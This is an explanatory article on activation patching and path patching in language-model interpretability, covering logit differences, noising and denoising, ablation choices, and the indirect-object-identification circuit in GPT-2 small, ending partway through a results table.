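# Activation patching and the search for task circuits in language models

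## What does it mean to find a circuit in a language model?

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Two of its best-known results concern GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the parts that complete a sentence with the right person's name. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the parts that complete a span of years with a later year. Both groups called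 what they found a circuit, a term with a fairly exact meaning that depends on how this kind of model is built.

### Tokens and logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2 keeps frequent strings whole and splits rarer ones. Hanna and colleagues point out that "1700" is a single token, while the less common "1732" is split into "17" and "32". Their experiment relies on this split, because it lets a prompt stop after "17" and leave the model to predict the last two digits.

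The model outputs one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". If a model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" a logit of 11.5, the logit difference is 3.5, and "Mary" is *e*^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token, so it is zero when the two are equally probable and negative when the wrong one is more probable. Over 100,000 similar sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and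 the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names.

### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

The model turns tokens into logits by updating a vector at each token position. These vectors make up the residual stream, and in a small model each is several hundred numbers long. Each vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position. GPT-2 small then applies 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each head and MLP layer reads from the stream, computes a result, and adds it back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits.

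*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for layers to communicate. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At the current position a head computes a query, and at that position and every earlier one it computes a key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position gets, and the weights add up to 1. The head also computes a value at each position, averages the values using the weights, and passes the average through an output matrix. In symbols, the head's output at position *i* is

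output(*i*) = Σ A(*i*, *j*) · x(*j*) · W_V · W_O, summed over positions *j* up to *i*,

where x(*j*) is the stream at position *j*, A(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Queries and keys appear only inside A, so they settle where the head looks, while the value and output matrices settle what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are completely separable. A head might copy whatever name it attends to, for example, and an earlier component could then change which name gets through by altering the query alone, leaving the copying as it was.

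An MLP layer works on each position separately, without access to earlier tokens. It expands the position's vector into a wider set of units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and projects the result back down. In the year-span sentence, the MLP layers at the final position can therefore use the start year only if an attention head has already carried it there.

Researchers refer to heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

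### From a running sum to a graph

Because components only add to the stream, the vector that head 9.6 reads is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLP layers in layers 0 to 8. The output of head 2.3 is one term in that sum, so we can say that head 2.3 feeds head 9.6 directly. In the same sense, every component connects directly to all components in later layers.

We can therefore draw the model as a directed graph without loops. Each component is a node, as are the embedding and the final logits, and each edge carries one component's output into another's input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the code that runs a model never handles these long-range edges one by one, because it only keeps a running total of the components' outputs. The graph describes the same arithmetic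 in a form that lets a researcher intervene on one connection at a time.

The size of the graph depends on how finely we divide the model. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them, but each has an edge to that layer's MLP. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. If each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, the number of edges rises to roughly 32,000, the figure Conmy and colleagues use. Unlike the coarser graph, this one separates edges into a head's query, which affect where the head looks, from edges into its value, which affect what it copies. We can divide the model further by giving every token position, or every neuron inside an MLP layer, its own node.

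The additive structure also explains why logit difference is such a popular measure. The logits come from the same sum, so each component makes its own direct contribution to the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. When John is repeated, it adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour, whatever the other components do. Its effect on Mary's probability, however, depends on the existing logit difference. If the two names were the only options, it would raise Mary's probability from 50% to 73% if the logits started equal, but only from 97% to 99% if Mary's was already 3.5 higher.

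Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component reads it and again before the unembedding. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so the division into separate contributions holds only if one treats that factor as fixed. A logit difference is also ambiguous, since it can rise because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that crudely damaging the model can produce the second effect, and advise checking the individual scores too.

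### What "circuit" claims

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that researchers propose as responsible for some behaviour. In practice, "responsible" means that the behaviour survives when researchers keep the circuit running normally and knock out everything else.

Definitions also differ on whether a circuit must be minimal and on what counts as a node. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda observe that much of the literature does not claim to have found the smallest one. The term comes from earlier work on image models, where the nodes were features, meaning interpretable directions in the network's internal space. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a whole attention head is a much coarser unit.

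Recent papers are more explicit about how much the definition of a circuit leaves to the researcher. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, meaning that the circuit one finds depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the match with the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) always evaluates a circuit together with a stated rule for what replaces the parts outside it. It seems right to read older results this way too, because deleting a head's output and replacing it with an average are different interventions, and a subgraph that works under one may fail under the other.

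### What fixes a task

The behaviour also needs a precise definition. Researchers can't run a model on an English description such as "working out who receives the drink". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that tasks in this field are human concepts without a formal specification, and that a dataset stands in for them. In patching experiments, a task consists of a set of clean prompts that elicit the behaviour, a matched set of corrupted prompts in which the necessary information is missing or different, and a metric.

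| | Indirect object identification (IOI) | Year span (greater-than) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 |
| Correct continuation | Mary | any two digits above 32 |
| Corrupted prompt | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 |
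| Metric | logit difference, Mary minus John | probability difference |

The year-span task has many right answers, so there is no single pair of tokens to compare. Hanna and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the end years above the start year and subtract the probabilities of the others. This gives a score from −1 to 1.

Each corrupted prompt keeps the wording and grammar of its clean partner and changes only the detail that determines the answer. A prompt with three different names has no repeated name to show which person is the recipient. When the start year is 1701, almost any ending is valid, and a component that normally favours endings above 32 will favour endings above 01 instead.

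The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find, because patching can only explain the difference between the two prompts. Suppose the original prompt is a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives away some milk, and the corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that comparing these prompts picks out the components that track which name is the answer and where it appears. The comparison would miss any component that only detects that *some* name has occurred twice, because that is true of both prompts. Finding such a component requires a corrupted prompt in which no name is repeated.

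### Why looking is not enough

Researchers produced many visualisations of attention weights in the late 2010s, because the weights are easy to read off and seem to show what the model is using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed over whether attention explains anything. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), the field came to regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations. One reason is that a head's output depends on the attention weight multiplied by a vector. If that vector is close to zero, the head can attend heavily to a token and move almost nothing from it.

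Probes were the other main tool. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) counts this gap between correlation and causation among the method's main limitations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that a probe can read a property from a model's vectors even when the model hardly uses that property to make its predictions. They worked with BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides. Using BERT's final vectors, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed every direction from which a linear probe could recover that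 property, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they did the same for broad part-of-speech categories, which a probe could read with 92% accuracy, word prediction fell from 94% to 62%. Removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across the six properties they tested, how accurately a probe could read a property had no reliable relation to how much removing it reduced word-prediction accuracy.

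When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy slightly, by just under one percentage point. They also suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and merely carry them along afterwards. Even so, being able to read information from a layer with a probe doesn't show that the model relies on it there.

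The researchers separated the two cases with an intervention, changing something inside the model and watching what happened to its predictions. Hanna and colleagues decided against probes in their study of years for the same reason, since a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Activation patching applies this causal test to individual heads, MLP layers and the edges between them, with replacement values taken from the corrupted prompt.

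## How does activation patching show which parts matter?

A basic patching experiment runs the model three times. Suppose we want to know how much head 9.6 helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and we use the Alice, Bob and Charlie version as the corrupted prompt.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the output of head 9.6, and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
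2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.6 with the stored one. Every later layer then computes as usual from the altered residual stream. Record the logit difference a third time.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

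Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 in the patched run. The gap between the two prompts is 4, and patching this one head closes 3 of it, so the patch restores 75% of the behaviour.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a patch in the notation of causal inference, where do(*n* ← *v*) means forcing component *n* to take the value *v* whatever its inputs are. Let *n*(x) be the component's activation on prompt x, M(x) the model's output, and L the metric. Their formula puts corrupted values into a clean run. With the prompts swapped to match our example, it becomes

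effect(*n*) = L(M(x_corrupted | do(*n* ← *n*(x_clean)))) − L(M(x_corrupted)).

Dividing by the whole gap gives the normalised effect:

normalised effect(*n*) = effect(*n*) / (L(M(x_clean)) − L(M(x_corrupted))) = (2.5 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) always reports logit differences on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Scores can fall outside that range. For example, a head that works against the right answer gets a negative score. The scores of different components also don't have to add up to 1, because an early head and a later head that relays its output can both get credit for the same information.

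Researchers usually repeat the third step for every component of interest and average over many pairs of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise first patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then patching individual heads and MLP layers once it is clear roughly where the information travels.

### Where the method came from

The idea comes from a branch of statistics called causal mediation analysis. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches make them take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output. These effects are much easier to measure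 in a model than in a patient, because researchers can rerun a model on the same sentence but can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

One study used these methods to measure gender bias in GPT-2. In its worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word, measured as the proportional increase in the ratio, was about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", a method now called activation patching. To find the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

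For attention heads, they used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They then replaced a head's attention weights with its weights for the same sentence ending in "he". This changes where the head attends but not its value and output matrices, so it is narrower than replacing the head's whole output. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads their search picked were all in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which lowered the total that the 10 heads matched.

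Patching parts one at a time can understate their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. But when Vig and colleagues patched every neuron separately and added up the effects, the total was 4.0, compared with 112.3 for patching them together. Part of the gap probably arises because the measure is a ratio of two probabilities. Effects that add in a logit difference multiply in such a ratio, so ten neurons that each raise it by 10% together raise it by 159%. Attention heads had far smaller effects on this measure, and their separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect.

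In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test a specific guess about what an activation represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think a vector inside it holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace that vector with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the guess is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other answer counts against the guess, even if the patch changed the output a great deal, so this test is harder to pass than one that only checks whether a component matters.

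The real case Geiger and colleagues studied was BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of quantifiers and negations, like "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% of the test items right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. They guessed that BERT first works out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines these relations into an answer. To test this, they took 1,000 examples, swapped a chosen vector between every pair, and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap produced the predicted answer. For nearly all the phrases they tested, this group was a significant share of the examples for BERT and much smaller for the LSTM. For the relation between the two object phrases, swaps succeeded at only a few locations, although a probe could read that relation from almost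 every location they tried.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to study how a model recalls facts, and called the method causal tracing. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", and then restored clean activations one location at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

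Restoring a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring ten MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject when they process its last token, and that attention later copies the result to where the model uses it.

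### Noising and denoising

Meng and colleagues put clean activations into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same component.

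Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show that the result of patching a component can depend on which run is patched. In the circuit, components A and B feed a third, C, and only C affects the output. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. If C needs both of them (A AND B), turning A off in the clean run breaks the output, but turning A on in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still off. If C needs only one of them (A OR B), turning A off in the clean run does nothing because B is still on, but turning A on in the corrupted run restores the output.

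| Patch to A alone | C needs A AND B | C needs A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising (A off in the clean run) | output breaks | no change |
| Denoising (A on in the corrupted run) | no change | output restored |

The same holds for B, and both methods find C in either case. Noising therefore misses parts that can substitute for one another, while denoising misses parts that work only together. A researcher who runs a sweep in only one direction and takes a zero effect to mean that a part does nothing will sometimes be badly wrong.

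Heimersheim and Nanda's second invented example is closer to a real model, and involves completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since damaging any of them breaks the completion, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output fails because the word at the second position is still wrong. Restoring the neuron works even though everything before it remains corrupted, because its stored value was computed from both "Nobel" and "Peace". A successful denoising patch therefore locates a point that the information passes through, but may leave everything upstream of that point undetected.

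The choice of corrupted prompt can change this result. If we replace only "Nobel" and leave "Peace" in place, the neuron lacks one input instead of two, and denoising the head is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this for exploratory work. In their experience, denoising tends to be too insensitive and noising too sensitive, and a narrow change helps with both problems.

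Trained models do contain components joined by OR. Sometimes a later head that normally contributes little takes over when an earlier one fails. Noising the earlier head then understates its importance but rarely hides it completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which later parts of a model made up for about 70% of what a damaged component had contributed, leaving about 30% visible.

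### What to put in an activation's place

Noising needs a replacement value, and the simplest is zero. Because each head adds its output to the residual stream, setting that output to zero is the same as deleting the head. But Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later components may depend on that vector as a constant. Deleting the head then removes the constant along with the information that varies with the prompt, so the resulting damage is weak evidence of the head's role in the task. Wang and colleagues also found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice.

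Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. If a head always writes a name, but a different one each time, the average still indicates that there is a name but no longer indicates which. The choice of prompts therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names rather than IOI sentences, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and the average would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They averaged separately within each sentence template so that a given position always held the same part of speech.

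An average can still be a vector that the model never produces. If a head writes one of two opposite vectors depending on the prompt, its mean output is close to zero and matches neither. Conmy and colleagues cite this kind of argument for taking the replacement from a run on another prompt, since that value does occur in the model's normal operation. The replacement can still be unnatural in combination with the other activations, because the rest of the network is processing a different prompt.

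Using another prompt also lets researchers choose which information to change. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component has an effect if the component carries any useful information, such as that the text is in English. Heimersheim and Nanda propose swapping in activations from other prompts. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language, while those from an Italian version of the sentence do the reverse. Researchers can also compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to look for the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

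Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. This method needs no second prompt, so it works even when no replacement word of the right length exists. They used noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. At one standard deviation, the noise reduced performance so little that a patch had hardly any loss to restore.

### How much the choices change the answer

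Zhang and Nanda compared different corruptions and metrics on the same models and tasks. To study facts in GPT-2 XL, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the subject either by adding noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by swapping in the other subject. They then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was hardly noticeable. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

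Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike those that occurred in training, and they looked for signs of this in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads that copy the recipient's name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on that name on average. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads shift their attention to "John". Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

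Damage from noise was also harder to undo. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the earlier heads that steer this attention. The normalised logit difference returned to 1.04 with swapped names, slightly more than full recovery, but reached only 0.49 with noise. According to Wang and colleagues, head 0.10 helps to detect the repeated name, but with noise it appeared harmful.

This is decent evidence that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove, though Zhang and Nanda call it tentative. The gap in the factual task may also have a second cause. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so swapping them leaves a lot of information about the subject unchanged, and patching can't detect that information. Noise removes it too, which gives the MLP layers more to restore. But on some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a model with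 6 billion parameters, swapping tokens produced a stronger concentration than noise did.

The choice of which token to corrupt also affected the results. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They missed most of the three copying heads when they altered the second "John", but almost every combination of methods found all three when they altered the first two names instead.

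Patching can miss a component entirely because of the metric used. Wang and colleagues had also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda detected both with logit difference, but with probability and swapped names they missed 11.10. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Patching 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they detected neither head with it. Logit difference, which has no floor, still detected both.

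Measuring probability instead of logit difference also changed which tokens seemed important in the factual task. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had a larger effect than the last one by logit difference.

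They then tested restoring several layers together. For windows of three, five and ten MLP layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak. A window of clean layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or the layers may do something together that none of them does alone. Either way, the effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

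Meng and colleagues had corrupted the subject with noise, measured probability and patched windows of ten layers. In these experiments, each of those choices made some part of their pattern look sharper. The middle MLP layers may well play the role that Meng and colleagues proposed, but anyone who had started with swapped subjects, logit differences and single layers would have seen a much fainter pattern and might not have proposed that role.

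Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible and measuring logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most when metrics disagree. But a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model, and this risk is greatest when the corrupted prompt has the opposite answer. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a patch that damages the model so that it favours neither name gives a logit difference of 0. This is halfway between the two values, so the normalised effect is 50% even though the model has recovered nothing.

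Two other common metrics are Kullback–Leibler divergence and accuracy. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved from those of the clean run. It detects the effects of both helpful and harmful heads, but it also includes changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. It works poorly for finding components because, when many of them each contribute a little, it attributes the whole effect to whichever one happens to change the top-ranked answer. Accuracy is more useful for checking whether a finished circuit performs the task correctly.

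### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. If noising head A lowers the logit difference by 3, A may have written directly in favour of "Mary", supplied something that a later head B used, or both. Ordinary patching doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Meng and colleagues had already separated some of these routes. They restored the clean residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP layers at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped recover the correct answer, but restoring it in higher layers still did. They saw no such change when they held the attention layers fixed instead. Information from the lowest layers evidently had to pass through the later MLP layers to affect the answer.

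Wang and colleagues turned this kind of freezing into a general procedure, which they named path patching. It measures how much a sender, which is one attention head, influences the output through a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
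2. Run the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean output. Record the value that the receiver would get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with nothing frozen, and overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

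Freezing the other heads in the third run stops the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. In the fourth run the sender is back to normal, so the only difference from a clean run is what the receiver got from the sender. Later components then react to the receiver's changed output as they normally would. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

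A small invented model shows what this adds. Head A writes 1 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and a later head B copies A's output. In one version of the model, the logit difference is 3 × B, so A affects it only through B. In the other, it is 2 × A + B, so A affects it both directly and through B. Both versions give a logit difference of 3 on clean prompts.

| Fall in logit difference after corrupting | A acts only through B | A acts directly and through B |
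|---|---|---|
| A's whole output | 3 | 3 |
| the path from A to the logits | 0 | 2 |
| the path from A to B | 3 | 1 |

The two versions give the same result when A is patched as a whole, but different results under path patching. In this toy model, the effects of the two paths add up to the whole effect. They may not in a real transformer, because attention heads and MLP layers are nonlinear.

Choosing B's query, key or value as the receiver shows whether A influences where B attends or what B copies.

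The word "direct" has two meanings in this literature. Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" for the part of a word change's effect that bypasses the chosen mediator. For Wang and colleagues, a head's direct effect on the logits is the part that passes through no other attention head. It may still pass through MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues recompute those layers in the third run. If an MLP layer transforms a head's output on the way to the receiver, their results therefore don't separate the layer's contribution from the head's. Freezing the MLP layers too would narrow the test to the single edge between the two heads.

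### From one edge to a whole path

Even a single edge can lie on several paths from input to output. Suppose head A receives information from two earlier sources, and head B sends its output both to a later head and directly to the logits. The edge from A to B then lies on four paths. Corrupting the edge affects all four, because A's corrupted output reflects both corrupted sources and the change in B spreads through both of its outgoing connections. Patching a whole path would corrupt only one of the four.

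Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, worked out how to do this for any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every route gets its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each route: through both layers, through f₁ only, through f₀ only, and through neither. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, we use the corrupted input for the x that passes through f₀ and then f₁, and the clean input for the other three. If the model's output stays the same, the claim holds for those prompts. This test measures what Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, calls a path-specific effect.

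The number of paths doubles with every layer. GPT-2 small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, so it has 2²⁴ paths, or almost 17 million, even before we divide the attention layers into heads or count movement between token positions. That is too many to test one by one, so researchers name a limited set of paths as important and corrupt all the others together.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 confidently predicts "athan", because "athan" followed "N" earlier. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a minimal explanation, in which an earlier head labels each token with the one before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose label matches the current token, and copies it. If this explanation is right, only a few paths should matter. The induction head's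 query should depend only on the current token, its value only on the token it copies, and its key only on the earlier head's output.

The researchers tested the list on a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, scoring it by how closely the patched model reproduced the original model's loss on each token. A score of 0% meant the patched model did no better than if the induction heads didn't matter, and 100% meant a perfect match. The minimal list scored 28.2%. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the same token. Adding those routes to the list raised the score to 48.6%. When each input was tested separately, the score for the value rose from 64.1% to 86.2%, and the score for the query from 48.7% to 72.6%. The score for the key barely improved, reaching 55.8%, which suggests that the induction heads match on more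 of the preceding text than a single token.

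## How does GPT-2 small identify the indirect object?

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They started at the logits and worked backwards, at each step looking for the heads that feed into the ones they had already found. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Each head matters at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

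A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The main part of the circuit does roughly this. The circuit also has heads that lower the right answer's score, and heads that contribute little until an experimenter removes others.

### The prompts

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every inserted word is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up position by position. In most templates one person gives the other something, but in two the pair have a long argument and the sentence ends with one speaking to the other. Each template has two versions, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening pair, so a model that always chose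 the first name would be right only half the time. The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names.

The model's 99.3% success rate on these sentences measures only how often it gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a stricter test, whether the first word the model generates is the correct name, and measured 79.7% on 300 prompts. The two percentages are compatible because the stricter test also counts a word that is neither name as a failure. The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. The choice of object therefore affects what the model writes next, even though it looks irrelevant to the task.

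### The heads that write the answer

The first round of path patching measured each head's direct effect on the logits at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while corrupting 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

From the final position, the three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. Across 500 sentences, how much a head attended to a name correlated above 0.81 with how much its output raised that name's logit. The researchers also took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result to logits. The head's copy score was the percentage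 of cases in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers named the three heads Name Mover Heads.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called the Negative Name Mover Heads, have attention patterns similar to those of the Name Mover Heads, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of their output reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head treated the same way.

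### The heads that direct attention

Copying explains how "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The cause could lie in their values, keys or queries. Their value matrices appear simply to copy. The key at "Mary" is also an unlikely cause, because it depends only on the text up to that point, where no name has been repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the query, which the Name Movers compute at the final "to".

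Using path patching into the Name Movers' queries, the researchers found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Their attention from the final position to the second "John" averages 0.51. When the researchers corrupted all four paths at once, the Name Movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". In a normal run, these heads therefore reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. The researchers called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause.

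### A name or a place

The four S-Inhibition Heads could steer attention away from "John" by using either which name is repeated or where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. Both pick out the same word in an ordinary sentence, so the researchers separated them by running the model on altered sentences and patching the heads' outputs into runs on the original sentences.

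Suppose the original is our sentence about Mary and John. If the altered sentence opens with "Alice and Bob" and Bob is the giver, the repeated name is still the second of the pair, but it is no longer one of the original names. If it opens with "John and Mary" and John is the giver, the repeated name is the same but now comes first. The table gives an example of each of the six combinations, with the average logit difference between the original names after patching.

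| Opening names and giver in the altered sentence | Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, John | original (+1) | original (+1) | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob, Bob | original (+1) | unrelated (0) | 2.45 | 2.31 |
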